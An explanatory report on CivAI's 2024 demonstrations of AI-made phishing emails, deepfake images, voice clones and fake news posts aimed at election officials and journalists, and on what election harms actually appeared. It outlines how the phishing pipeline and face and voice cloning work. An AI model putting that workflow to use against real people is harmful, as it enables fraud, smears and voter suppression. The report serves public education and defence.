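# CivAI's deepfake and voice-cloning demonstrations and the 2024 US elections

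## What is CivAI, and how do its demonstrations make a fake?

The Civic AI Security Program, usually called CivAI, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches people what artificial intelligence can do through live demonstrations. Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara founded it in 2023. Before the US elections of November 2024, they showed officials, reporters and members of the public how quickly ordinary software could produce a fake email, photograph, recording or news story, often about the person watching.

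Many of these fakes are deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. A voice clone is computer-generated speech that imitates a particular person, which software can produce from just a short recording of them. Several state laws use the wider term "synthetic media" for images, audio and video made or altered with AI. CivAI also demonstrates text-only fakes, mainly personalised phishing, which is a fraudulent message that uses public facts about one target to get passwords or money from them.

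Hansen and Hiregowdara are software engineers who met at Qualia, a real estate software company that Hansen co-founded. Hansen told Pluribus News in May 2025 (*AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*) that they had always thought AI would matter a great deal, but that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 convinced them the effects would arrive within a couple of years. Their early work was on cybercrime, for state and local governments. That is why the demonstrations later used as election warnings are on a web page titled *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats*. By December 2026, CivAI counted more than 100 briefings since its founding. At that time, its leadership page listed Hiregowdara as chief executive and did not list Hansen.

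CivAI expects live demonstrations to persuade policymakers more than warnings do. Hansen told Ian Krietzberg, a technology reporter for the financial news site TheStreet, that policymakers have heard the warnings "a bajillion times" but react differently when the fake is about them and they can watch it appear. (Krietzberg's article also ran in an Oregon newspaper, the Hermiston Herald, as *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo* (2024).) CivAI even calls this kind of evidence "incontrovertible". A live demonstration does prove that the software can make this fake from these materials at this speed, but it doesn't show how often anyone does so with bad intent or how many people fall for the result.

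As of May 2025, the founders did not pitch specific policies in their sessions with lawmakers, according to Pluribus News. Hiregowdara hoped only that whatever lawmakers did would reflect "the actual present state of the technology". But Hansen had already told Krietzberg in February 2024 that there must be "higher-level, abstract restrictions" on how companies develop and release models. CivAI has since become an open advocate for regulation, though its founders may still not pitch policies in briefings. CivAI's *Press*, a running list of its media appearances, records a call in October 2025 for an independent US regulator to make sure that AI companies prevent catastrophic misuse. An August 2026 opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal, "Unregulated Open-Weight AI Is an Invitation to Disaster", argued for policies on powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

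### One reporter, four fakes

Krietzberg reported on a call in which CivAI ran its private demonstration suite with him as the target. The suite has four parts: phishing emails, fake images, voice clones, and fake news stories with matching social media posts.

Hansen pasted the address of Krietzberg's LinkedIn profile into the tool and picked a theme, a subpoena about a co-worker. About 30 seconds later, the tool produced a 300-word email that served Krietzberg with a subpoena in a made-up case. The email was full of legal language and surprisingly free of grammatical mistakes. The co-worker it implicated was real, and the software had found the name in Krietzberg's LinkedIn network. A link under the signature appeared to go to the sender's LinkedIn profile, but it led to an imitation of LinkedIn built to collect usernames and passwords.

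A careful person who gets an alarming email from a stranger will want to check who the stranger is, but following the link to do so gives away their password. Since people often reuse passwords, Hansen pointed out, one stolen login can open other accounts. CivAI later published a version of this demonstration, *The Future of Phishing*, which breaks the attack into three stages. The AI gathers facts about the target and proposes angles of approach, then it writes an email meant to make the target curious about the sender, and finally a false login page captures the password. Criminals already tailored fraud in this way, but only for a few valuable targets because it took hours of work. CivAI argues that when the work takes minutes, everyone becomes worth targeting.

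The tool made its images from a single photograph, Krietzberg's five-year-old LinkedIn picture. Within seconds it produced images of him playing the piano, receiving his high school diploma, wearing a suit, and standing with a longbow as a blond elf from *The Lord of the Rings*. Then, with a short text prompt and a click for each, it showed him behind bars in an orange jumpsuit, with a gun, and kicking a cat. He found this the most visceral part of the session, but described the pictures as "passable" and "somewhat off". His eyes were shut in the piano picture, though he usually plays with them open.

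Next Hansen copied in a YouTube video from 2022 in which Krietzberg interviewed an indie band. About a minute later, the group heard a clone of Krietzberg's voice say things he had never said. The people on the call thought it was remarkably close. Their opinion is weak evidence that the clone would fool anyone, because there were few of them, they all knew the voice was fake, and Krietzberg, like anyone, hears his own voice differently from the way others hear it. Nobody called a relative of his to test whether the clone would pass.

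The last fake was a story that seemed to come from the New York Times. Given a four-word prompt, the software took seconds to write that Krietzberg had won a triathlon and that rumours of performance-enhancing drugs hung over the victory. Krietzberg noted that nobody had asked for the rumours. The language model may tend to add drama, but the rumours could also have come from hidden instructions. Tools built on language models usually give the model standing instructions that the user never sees, and CivAI has not published any that it used. Like the images, the article was unconvincing under a little scrutiny, but Krietzberg observed that social media is not always the best place for scrutiny. Hansen pointed out that a flood of posts from accounts posing as local news outlets could scare voters away from the polls.

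All of these timings exclude the time spent building the tool. Professional engineers had already written the code that reads a LinkedIn page, built the imitation login site and laid out the false newspaper page. "We haven't trained any models," Hiregowdara told Krietzberg. "All we've done is stick them together." The fakes do require little new science, but the quote doesn't show how long the assembly took, or whether a fraudster with no programming skill could have managed it in 2024. However, one capable criminal could do that work once and then share or sell the result.

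### How the software keeps a face and copies a voice

CivAI has disclosed that its demonstrations combine publicly available, off-the-shelf models behind a single interface. It did not name the models in its launch material or to Krietzberg. The description below therefore covers how such systems generally work, and applying it to CivAI's own tools is an inference.

Most image generators of that period were diffusion models, which CivAI discussed when it explained deepfakes on television in December 2024. To train one, engineers take an enormous number of captioned pictures and add random speckle, called noise, in amounts ranging from a little to so much that nothing recognisable is left. A neural network learns to estimate which part of its input is noise. Once trained, it can start from pure noise, subtract some of what it estimates to be noise, and repeat until it has produced a clean,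 new picture. At every round the network also receives the prompt in numerical form, so each subtraction moves the picture slightly towards what the prompt describes, such as a man at a piano.

The model has probably never learnt what Ian Krietzberg looks like, so typing his name would produce a picture of a stranger. One way to fix this is to train the model on images of him. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of the trade in deepfake models of particular people, found that a light form of extra training can do this with as few as 20 images and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. The altered model can then draw that person in any scene.

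A quicker method leaves the generator unchanged. A separate network, trained to recognise faces, converts the photograph into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. Two photographs of the same person give more similar lists than photographs of different people, so the list roughly describes whose face it is. The generator takes this list alongside the prompt and draws a matching face at whatever angle and in whatever light the scene requires. Another method, face-swapping, starts with a picture of somebody else in the scene and replaces that person's face. Either method can work from a single photograph in seconds. CivAI's tool had one old profile picture and took seconds, so it very likely used something of this sort and did no extra training on its guests.

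This also explains why the pictures were convincing at a glance but not on closer inspection. A single head-and-shoulders portrait shows a lot about the face but almost nothing about the rest of the person. The generator has to fill in the build, hands, posture and expression with what is typical of its training pictures, so it can miss details such as Krietzberg keeping his eyes open at the piano.

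Voice cloning similarly separates what a person says from how that person sounds. A speech model first learns how text turns into sound from many hours of transcribed recordings of many speakers, including how vowels run into consonants, where a sentence rises and where a speaker breathes. A recording of a new speaker is then needed only to specify which voice to use. The software either extracts a numerical summary of features such as pitch, timbre and accent from the recording, or treats it as an opening that the model must continue in the same voice. Someone types a sentence, and the model produces the sound of that voice saying it.

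The sample can be short because the model has already learned the general patterns of speech. In August 2024, Hansen cloned a Scripps News correspondent's voice from 30 seconds of speech in an online video. (The minute or so in Krietzberg's session was how long the cloning took; he did not record how much of the interview the software used.) But half a minute of calm speech contains little evidence of how the person sounds when frightened or furious, so the clone's version of those emotions is a guess.

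Hiregowdara's claim that the demonstrations used no novel technology is easy to believe. In May 2024, Michigan Public's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* reported that some of the most popular cloning tools let users impersonate politicians. Popa, Pallath and colleagues (2025) write in *Deepfake Technology Unveiled* that voice cloning and face-swapping have become commodities.

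It is safest to say that CivAI's audiences saw fake still images, audio and text. Those are the fakes that Krietzberg and Scripps News describe CivAI making in front of them, and only one official summary of a session mentions video made live. Software for faking video does exist. A researcher interviewed by Columbia Magazine described feeding a short clip from YouTube or social media into a freely available model to get a talking video of the speaker.

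### The Deepfake Sandbox, and who may use what

CivAI built the Deepfake Sandbox for the public, most of whom never attended a private session. The free web page opened on 23 July 2024. Before then, an earlier version of CivAI's *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats* advertised it as *This Is Not You*. Visitors take or upload a selfie and get back a fake photograph of themselves, with no need for skill at writing prompts.

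CivAI gives two different times for this. In *Introducing the Deepfake Sandbox*, it invites visitors to "Create a deepfake of yourself in 5 seconds", while the press release, which Davies reposted as *Experts Launch New Deepfake Tool to Educate Public on AI Capabilities*, gives the time as "under 30 seconds". The figures are compatible because five seconds is the time for making the image, and the longer figure also includes learning something about generative AI. Both figures are CivAI's own, and a visitor who read the whole lesson would surely need more than half a minute.

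After the image appears, the Sandbox lesson covers the social consequences of deepfakes. It then gives examples of what AI had become able to do in the previous two years, including fluent spoken conversation, the reading of brain scans, and short video clips (which do not show the visitor). It finishes with a timeline of risks that society may face. Elections are not prominent in this general lesson about AI, though visitors might think of the election as one application. On the launch page, CivAI singles out two misuses, sexual images made without consent and the loss of trust in photographs and video, including as legal evidence. The press release lists democracy among the things at risk, but it mentions election interference in connection with the private demonstrations.

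CivAI says it keeps the private suite closed "to prevent any possibility of misuse". Organisations must apply through a form and be approved before they can see it, but the page does not list the criteria. Approved organisations may be able to run demonstrations themselves, since CivAI gave its tool to the Arizona secretary of state's office, whose security chief then ran the demonstration for other officials.

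CivAI has not explained why it made only the image maker public, but the likely reason is that its other tools would be more useful to criminals. A criminal could use a cloned voice, a false news page or a working phishing email as soon as it was made. The press release mentions the cloned voice of a loved one asking for money, and a public voice-cloning page would help anyone planning such a call. A fake photograph made from the visitor's own selfie is less useful to a criminal, provided the selfie really is the visitor's own.

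There are few safeguards to enforce that condition. CivAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024) for the Sandbox is mostly about protecting the user. The server deletes the selfie and the fake as soon as it has finished, unless the user shares the picture on social media, in which case CivAI stores it so that the link will work. CivAI does not sell personal information, and it intends the page for people aged 16 and over. The policy mentions no check that the face in the photograph belongs to the person submitting it. Consent was simpler in the private sessions, because the target was usually in the room or on the call and had agreed to take part. The software itself did not require that agreement. It needed only a profile address and a link to a public video, and the demonstration was meant to show how little was required.

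CivAI has since opened more of its work to the public, with some care over who can be a target. In *The Future of Phishing*, it asks visitors to name a public figure or a fictional character rather than someone they know, such as a colleague. It also released a generator of false election-day posts to the public after the 2024 vote. In August 2025, it released *We Need to Talk*, a game in which players use their own voices to try to win over AI characters. CivAI said the game took six months to develop.

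## Who saw the demonstrations before the 2024 elections, and how did the press report them?

Between late April and late May 2024, CivAI gave private demonstrations in the states of Washington, Texas, Arizona and Massachusetts. Other groups also saw demonstrations, but these are the best documented because a reporter or the host at each one recorded who the target was and what the software made.

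### Washington and Texas

Washington's Public Disclosure Commission, which enforces the state's campaign finance laws, was drafting rules on synthetic media in April 2024. A 2023 state law lets people sue the sponsor of a political advertisement that uses synthetic media of them without a disclaimer, and the legislature had told the commission to write disclosure rules to go with it. Under the draft, campaigns would have to name the company that supplied the AI and describe how they had targeted their audience.

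CivAI appeared at the monthly meeting of the Washington State Public Disclosure Commission on 24 April, in a hotel in Vancouver, Washington. The commission's (2024) agenda scheduled the draft rules for two o'clock and deepfakes for three. CivAI shared the 45-minute slot with Jevin West, who directs a misinformation research centre at the University of Washington, and Oren Etzioni, founder of the deepfake-detection nonprofit TrueMedia.org. Etzioni was hardly independent of CivAI, which describes TrueMedia as a partner that was already using its demos.

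Hansen targeted Jay Inslee, the governor, whose office appoints the commissioners. Jefferies, who covered the meeting for a local newspaper, reports in *Washington State Public Disclosure Commission discusses AI, money in politics* that within minutes Hansen had a picture of Inslee being booked into a jail, a recording in Inslee's voice, and an article about the governor's "crimes" that seemed to come from the New York Times. He then translated the article into Russian in seconds. The Washington State Public Disclosure Commission adds in its own summary that the founders demonstrated personalised phishing, and that they made video as well as pictures and audio, though Jefferies does not mention video.

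Hansen wanted the commissioners to understand that the technology already existed and would soon be as easy to use against a school board member as against a governor. The Russian translation is harder to explain, since anyone trying to deceive American voters from abroad would need to translate from Russian into English. Hansen gave the reasoning in Texas five days later, when he said that a shortage of people who write fluent English had held hostile states back.

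The draft rules were not well suited to the kind of forgery shown in the demonstration. The Washington law depends on finding a sponsor to sue, and a court may not be able to reach whoever is behind a forged newspaper page posted anonymously from another country. The commission's lawyer, Sean Flynn, called the law and rules only an "incremental step".

CivAI testified in the Texas House, although CivAI's press list gives the Senate. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2024) for 29 April puts Hansen before the House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies, under the heading "Dangers Presented by Artificial Intelligence". Nobody from CivAI is on the Legislature's list for a Senate hearing on AI that August.

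At the committee's first hearing, members delivered their opening statements through AI copies of their voices, according to KENS 5's *Texas lawmakers studying the impact of artificial intelligence hold first hearing*. The committee's chairman, Giovanni Capriglione, then volunteered to be CivAI's target. He later told the Dallas television station WFAA, in *A North Texas lawmaker says AI will impact Texas jobs*, that the software needed only his LinkedIn profile. The software used the profile to identify his county, choose the Fort Worth Star-Telegram as the local paper and copy its typeface. The resulting post warned of unconfirmed reports of an armed person near polling places in Southlake, his home town, and said most of them would close early. Hansen asked the committee to imagine the post going out in the middle of election day.

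The Texas House of Representatives' *Interim Report* (2024) also names the software used in the demonstration: ChatGPT for the emails and news stories, Stable Diffusion for the pictures, and the commercial service ElevenLabs for the voices. All three were available to the public, as CivAI had claimed. The committee used a language model to summarise the testimony before human editors worked on the summary, so the report is better evidence for the names of the tools than for Hansen's exact words.

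Hansen also gave the committee policy advice on the same day as the demonstration. He favoured making it illegal to produce deepfakes of people without their consent, preferred civil suits to criminal penalties, and wanted social media platforms to label AI-made content. This seems inconsistent with the statement in Pluribus News a year later that the founders do not pitch lawmakers on specific policies. CivAI may have distinguished between testifying and giving a briefing, since some of the advice came in reply to members' questions and the committee also published recommendations from its other witnesses.

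### Arizona

On 9 May 2024 Adrian Fontes, who runs Arizona's elections as secretary of state, held a tabletop exercise for journalists in Mesa. In such an exercise, officials role-play an emergency and decide under time pressure how to respond to invented events. The session was a version of one his office had run for more than 150 election workers in December 2023. Anchorage Daily News' *In Arizona, election workers trained with deepfakes to prepare for 2024* (2024) credits the Brennan Center, a law and policy group, and the Elections Group, a consultancy, with helping to develop the December exercise. Fontes told Scripps News that he wanted the press to understand beforehand how Arizona ran its elections, in case something went wrong in November.

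Hiregowdara spoke before the exercise began. *In role-playing elections officials for a day, journalists grapple with AI trickery* (MacDonald-Evoy, 2024) describes him choosing local reporter Hank Stephenson from the audience and creating fake material about him in real time. The software took details from Stephenson's public LinkedIn profile and, after a few prompts, produced a story about him committing fraud and a picture of him in an orange jumpsuit. The picture had a New York Times watermark.

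Stephenson already had more experience with deepfakes than most people in the room. His news outlet, the Arizona Agenda, had made a deepfake video of Senate candidate Kari Lake that March to warn readers about AI misinformation. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), the video fooled even Stephenson at first.

The audience also watched an artificial Fontes, labelled as AI-generated, explain the dangers of deepfakes and then continue in German and French. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that Toshi Hoo of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting group, made the fakes of Fontes and of several county election supervisors. Hoo spoke at the same event as CivAI, so a reader could easily credit his videos to CivAI, which made something from scratch in front of the audience.

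CivAI's talk was separate from the game that followed, in which teams of reporters ran imaginary counties. Each team had $30,000 to spend on protections such as cybersecurity checks and staff training. The game covered six months of campaigning, with each day lasting a few seconds, and the organisers repeatedly introduced new problems. In one, MacDonald-Evoy's team received an email asking for their username and password, then a follow-up voicemail in the voice of a state official. They thought the voice sounded wrong and rang the official to check.

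### Massachusetts

Later in May, Hansen gave a demonstration in a hearing room at the Massachusetts State House. The target was Dennis Rosner, an aide to state senator Barry Finegold. GBH News, part of Boston's public broadcaster, describes four fakes:

- an email, personalised from Rosner's LinkedIn profile, urging him to oppose a Biden administration clean energy tax that did not exist;
- a recording in Rosner's voice, cloned from a YouTube clip;
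- a social media post, apparently from a local news outlet, reporting that officials in his home town were now charging for parking at polling places;
- a New York Times page with his photograph and the headline "Massachusetts Aide Fired for Leaking Sensitive Data to China".

Finegold was trying to pass a deepfake law that same week. His bill would have banned media containing "a deceptive or fraudulent deepfake depicting a candidate or political party" within 90 days of an election, unless it carried a disclaimer that AI had made it. He was also trying to attach the language to the state budget, which the Senate was then debating.

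As worded, the bill would probably have covered none of the four fakes. Rosner was not a candidate, and the parking post depicted nobody. The demonstration did support the worry behind the bill, because Hansen could easily have faked a candidate, as the Inslee picture shows. But a law about candidates' likenesses would not have covered the parking post, the only one of the four fakes aimed at voters.

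### How the tool spread

Arizona then began running the demonstration without CivAI. Michael Moore, the chief information security officer in Fontes's office, told Pluribus News that he had shown it to election officials in all 15 of the state's counties and to three or four other secretary of state offices. This is the widest recorded use of the tool outside CivAI, and it probably reached many people who run polling places. The article doesn't give attendance figures. It also doesn't date the showings, and Moore was speaking in May 2025, so some may have taken place after the election.

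The same is true of several other audiences that Pluribus News lists: staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the federal agency that sets technical standards), a working group of lawmakers from several states, and police from the Washington, D.C., area. Scripps News mentioned in August 2024 that AARP, the organisation for older Americans, had received CivAI's materials. CivAI's overall count of briefings includes some from later years and some on unrelated subjects such as biological risk, so it doesn't show how many people saw the election demonstrations before the vote.

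CivAI gave a demonstration for legislative staff in Sacramento in May 2025, after the 2024 elections. Common Cause California and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy sponsored it, and Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic member of the state assembly, agreed to be the target. CivAI cloned his face and voice, and also showed false news stories and posts about polling stations closing because of threats. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (February 2026) still used the parking scenario, this time with a Virginia news outlet.

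CivAI reached officials who could act on what they saw, but they were not a representative group, and many had already started to act. Fontes had been training his staff on deepfakes for months before CivAI spoke at his event, Finegold already had a bill, and Capriglione led a committee set up to study AI. This makes it hard to credit the demonstrations with what the officials did next.

### What the reporters saw and checked

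CivAI's press list gives a rough chronology of the coverage. Excluding CivAI's own press releases, it has 23 items published in 2024 before election day, 5 November. Eight came out by the end of May, none in June or July, and 15 from August onwards. CivAI compiled the list itself, and it has mistakes besides the Texas one. It omits an article in Governing, a magazine for state and local officials, by a writer who was himself the target of a demonstration. The article was good publicity, so the omission looks like an oversight.

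In the spring, reporters mostly wrote about CivAI sessions they had attended. From August, as AI-made images of candidates and celebrities spread online, they increasingly asked CivAI to comment on fakes that other people had made. According to CivAI, CNN asked why a widely shared image was probably AI-generated, and the Guardian's article was about false voting information from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. These stories show that journalists had come to treat CivAI as an expert source, but not whether its demonstrations were sound.

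*'Lies are flooding feeds'* (2024), a story from the French news agency AFP that the Khaleej Times published on 5 August, quoted Hansen's prediction that most political fakes would aim to provoke anger and deepen partisan division. Diamond FM's version also describes him getting a chatbot to mass-produce false posts about polling places from one simple prompt. So AFP did see a demonstration, though a much smaller one than the officials saw.

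Reporters learned most from demonstrations that targeted them. The first of these was Ian Krietzberg's session for TheStreet in February 2024. In August, Hansen visited the Scripps News office and made deepfakes of Liz Landers, a national correspondent. He used one LinkedIn photograph to make pictures of her in a jail cell and in camouflage with a rifle, and he also cloned her voice. After Landers told him she came from Tallahassee, Florida, Hansen produced a fake headline, under the name of a real local news outlet, about a shooter near the city's polling places. He also made a post that appeared to come from the outlet's official account and told residents that voting would take place the next day instead.

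Governing's *How Local Election Officials Can Prepare for the Risks of AI*, by staff writer Carl Smith, came out as the election approached. Hansen wrote a prompt in Russian, and the software took Smith's photograph and biography from LinkedIn and produced a scandalous fake New York Times story about him, in what Smith called perfect English, along with a post to promote it. This demonstrated foreign interference, the reverse of the Inslee translation. Smith uses the name "sandbox" for the whole set of tools, including the private ones.

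ABC News covered the subject nationally in October in *AI deepfakes a top concern for election officials with voting underway* (Dwyer and Herndon, 2024), which was mainly about Arizona's exercises. One invented crisis in the exercises was a fake headline that reported shootings at polling places and a move of the vote to 6 November, which is very close to what Hansen had shown Landers. The article doesn't identify who wrote the headline. Hansen appears in the article as "Hanson", the co-founder of a group "tracking the use of A.I. in politics", but it describes no demonstration by him. He argued that keeping people from voting could be a bigger threat than trying to change their minds, but said it was "hard to know for sure" whether that would happen in 2024.

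The coverage supports CivAI's narrowest claim well. Reporters from unconnected outlets watched the software turn a few pieces of public information about a person into fakes, usually within seconds or minutes. The targets included a governor, a committee chairman, a legislative aide and several journalists. These firsthand accounts are much better evidence than the press release, which some outlets simply passed on. BOOM's *Deepfake Sandbox*, for example, repeats the release's opening almost word for word.

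But the sessions varied little. Krietzberg, Inslee, Stephenson and Landers were all shown in jail or in an orange jumpsuit, and five of the targets appeared in a fake New York Times story. CivAI had clearly built a routine around scenes and page layouts that it knew would work, and in each of these accounts one of the founders operated the tools. None of the reporters describes using the private tools themselves or trying to build an equivalent from the same public models. Either would have shown how much of the speed came from the AI and how much from CivAI's preparation.

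The reporters also did not check whether the fakes would deceive anyone. No reporter describes playing a clone to a colleague who hadn't been warned, or asking a few people from Tallahassee whether they would still vote after seeing the Tallahassee post. Scripps News called the copy of Landers's voice "uncanny" and Smith found his newspaper page "visually authentic", but both were judging something they had just watched Hansen make. Krietzberg was unusual in listing faults.

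Smith's article describes the nearest thing to such a test, using fakes that CivAI had no part in. Noah Praetz, the founder of the Elections Group, told him about tabletop exercises in which the trainers included AI-made instructions without announcing them, such as a fake voicemail from a state official making an unusual request. Praetz said this had to happen a couple of times before the election officials began to ask whether the voice was real.

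## Which election harms were the demonstrations meant to illustrate, and did they appear?

CivAI used its demonstrations to warn about four election harms: turnout suppression, smears, impersonation of election staff, and deception in languages that officials do not monitor. Turnout suppression here means keeping people from voting with false reports about voting dates and places, or about danger or costs at the polls. Some of these harms appeared in 2024, one of them before most of the demonstrations took place. Nobody has shown that AI-made fakes changed the result of a major US election that year.

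### The harms CivAI had in view

CivAI's *Voter Turnout Manipulation Using AI*, published after the 2024 election, gives the reasoning behind Hansen's view that turnout is an easier target than opinion: in a polarised country, voters are "loath to change their minds" about candidates, but a lie can trick them into not voting. They only need to believe the lie until the polls close, so a correction the next morning comes too late. The Tallahassee shooter and the Massachusetts parking charge were both lies of this kind.

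Smears may do more damage to local people than to famous ones. A governor has a press office and many journalists who will check a story about an arrest, while a school board candidate may have neither. Impersonating election staff threatens the election office itself, since a clerk who trusts a cloned voice or a tailored email may give away a password. A false post in a language nobody in the office reads can circulate longer before anyone corrects it.

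The federal government had already identified many of these harms. In January 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) described how attackers could use generative AI against voting processes, election offices, officials and vendors. It listed cloned voices of election staff, better phishing emails, compromising deepfakes of officials, and false information about when, where or how to vote. It also listed harms that do not appear in the recorded CivAI sessions, such as forged election records, malware, and floods of fake voter calls to overwhelm call centres. It did not list smears of candidates or private citizens, probably because CISA's job is to protect election systems.

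CISA judged that generative AI would probably not introduce new risks in 2024 but might amplify existing ones. CivAI's argument is compatible with this, because it is mostly about how cheaply people can now do what was already possible.

### The price of a false post

CivAI's public generator of election-day posts illustrates the argument that AI makes false posts faster and cheaper to write. A visitor chooses a city and a false scenario, such as violence at a polling place. The software writes a post for that city and shows it as it might have looked on X late in the morning of 5 November 2024. CivAI estimates that a person used to spend about 10 minutes searching for information and drafting such a post. With AI, it takes a fraction of a second and costs less than one cent.

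Suppose someone wants 10,000 tailored posts, roughly one for each local election jurisdiction in the United States. Writing them by hand, at 10 minutes each, would take one person about 1,667 hours, or 42 working weeks. Generating them by machine would cost under $100 and take less than three hours, even at a full second per post.

The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage. A propagandist without AI could write one post and use a simple script to insert the names of 10,000 cities. AI adds local detail and changes the wording each time. The varied wording matters because platforms can remove copies more easily. In Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer turned whistleblower, says people can keep tweaking a post until some versions get past the moderation rules.

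The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* identified 39 cases in which someone meant to deceive. It estimated that similar content would generally have cost little to make without AI.

A post prevents a vote only if it reaches someone who was going to vote, that person believes it, and they then stay at home instead of checking or going later. To use invented numbers, if each of the 10,000 posts reaches 50 people who still intend to vote, one in 50 believes it, and one in five of the believers gives up, the campaign prevents 2,000 votes. That is only one vote for every five places if the losses are spread across 10,000 places, but 2,000 lost votes in one county could decide an election.

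CivAI's mock post comes with 121 retweets already drawn in. In a real campaign, somebody would have to earn or buy that attention.

### What happened in 2024

The clearest case of turnout suppression with AI came on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary and shortly before Krietzberg's session with CivAI. Thousands of likely Democratic voters received a call in a clone of President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script, which included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, and a street magician made the recording for $150 using ElevenLabs. CivAI used the same commercial service in Texas.

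AI supplied only the voice. Kramer used a list of Democratic voters and a robocall company to reach people, and he had the calls display a former state party chair's phone number to make them look credible. The company placed 9,581 calls. CivAI's figure of 25,000 is probably the number Kramer first asked for, since the FCC quotes him requesting "probably 25k". Biden still won the primary as a write-in candidate, but his win doesn't show how many people the call kept at home.

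The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. The following June, however, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved its date. In a separate civil case that he did not contest, a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from doing the same thing nationwide. Associated Press' *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls* reports that he refused to pay the voters or the fine.

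Kramer testified that he meant the call to warn people about AI. That seems similar to CivAI's purpose, but unlike the New Hampshire voters, CivAI's audiences knew they were hearing a fake.

Foreign governments produced the nearest equivalent to CivAI's false news stories. CivAI points to OpenAI's reports that Iran had used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments aimed at American voters. OpenAI said in August 2024 that most of the social media posts it found had received few or no likes, shares or comments. A Russian operation called Doppelganger copied the websites of the Washington Post and other newspapers, much as CivAI copied the New York Times, and promoted some of its sites with AI-made advertisements. The US Justice Department seized 32 of the operation's web domains in September 2024 (Atlantic Council, 2024).

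The false Taylor Swift endorsement had less in common with CivAI's sessions. In August 2024 Donald Trump shared images, some AI-generated, that suggested Swift and her fans supported him. The episode may have backfired. When Swift endorsed Kamala Harris the next month, she wrote that the false endorsement had convinced her to be open about her own vote.

False reports of danger at polling places did occur on election day, as hoax bomb threats sent by email. The FBI said that many of them appeared to come from Russian email domains. Some polling places in Georgia closed briefly and stayed open later to make up the time. CivAI was right that someone would try to disrupt voting with invented danger, but people can make bomb threats without AI. The threats can also disrupt voting without reaching any voters, because officials have to act on them.

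The other two harms do not appear in CivAI's list of what happened in 2024, but they are also harder to trace. An election office that gives a password to a cloned voice may never find out, and one that does has reasons to keep quiet. Officials are also least likely to report false posts in languages they do not read.

CivAI conceded that the 2024 cases "probably didn't have much effect on the outcome", though it called them a preview of tactics that would shape later elections. It had spent the year warning about such tactics. Cait Conley, a CISA adviser, had made a similar assessment on election night, saying that generative AI had made foreign influence campaigns larger and more sophisticated but had created no new security concerns (Livesay 2024, *CISA's Conley*).

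### How fakes can be common and still change little

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argue that people should have expected this. Much of their case rests on research that predates generative AI. Political persuasion is difficult even for well-funded campaigns. In one review they cite, which combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. In another study, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact.

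Simon and Altay also think that supply never limited the effect of falsehoods. The internet already contained more false content than anyone could read. People mostly get political news from a few sources they trust, and those who consume a lot of misinformation tend to go looking for it. A more realistic fake is not necessarily more effective, because an old photograph with a false caption is often enough.

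The figures from 2024 fit this account. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites the News Literacy Project, which found that about 6 per cent of the US election misinformation it tracked involved AI. Meta reported that AI-made content was less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the year's elections. Both figures cover only items that somebody noticed and checked, so they would exclude a good fake that nobody recognised. They also do not measure how many people saw each item.

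This is a strong case against the idea that deepfakes would swing a national election by changing people's minds, but it is weaker against CivAI's main scenario. The experiments mostly tested messages meant to change which candidate people preferred. A false post about the polls having closed can work without changing anyone's preference, because people readily accept plain facts from sources they trust. Simon and Altay acknowledge that people do this, but reply that AI can hardly make a source more trustworthy. CivAI's fakes, however, imitated sources that people already trusted, such as a local newspaper or a familiar voice. Simon and Altay's point about audiences still holds, because copying a newspaper's logo does not give someone a way to reach its readers.

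Data from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, do not necessarily contradict them. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (IPIE, 2025) counted 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, an average of only about four per country. Four-fifths of those countries had at least one, and reports described 69 per cent of the incidents as harmful. The panel built its database from media reports, so "harmful" reflects how people described an incident, not a measured change in votes. The panel acknowledges in its press release (IPIE, 2025) that the effect on particular elections remains difficult to measure.

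The two findings are compatible because many people can try a cheap new tool while most of what they make goes unseen or reaches people who already agree with it. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reports that another group of researchers found no conclusive evidence that AI-made content had directly altered the result of any major election, including the US presidential election. They did find a growing risk to public trust in information.

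### What national figures could miss

A small average effect is less reassuring in a small election. If a false closure notice kept 40 people at home in a school board race decided by 30 votes, and nearly all of them supported the loser, the notice would have changed the winner. No national survey would detect this. Even a researcher who suspected it would struggle to confirm it, because turnout in a single precinct often varies by more than 40 votes for ordinary reasons such as the weather or a dull ballot.

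Voters may also be easier to influence in local elections. Simon and Altay allow that AI-made content could have a stronger effect where little other information is available. In later experiments, chatbots persuaded Canadians and Poles much more than Americans. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that Americans had already heard so much about their presidential candidates that new arguments moved them less. If he is right, voters' views of candidates for county office would be easier to change than their views of presidential candidates, since most voters know little about county candidates. But the experiments used conversations with a chatbot, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of a forged post.

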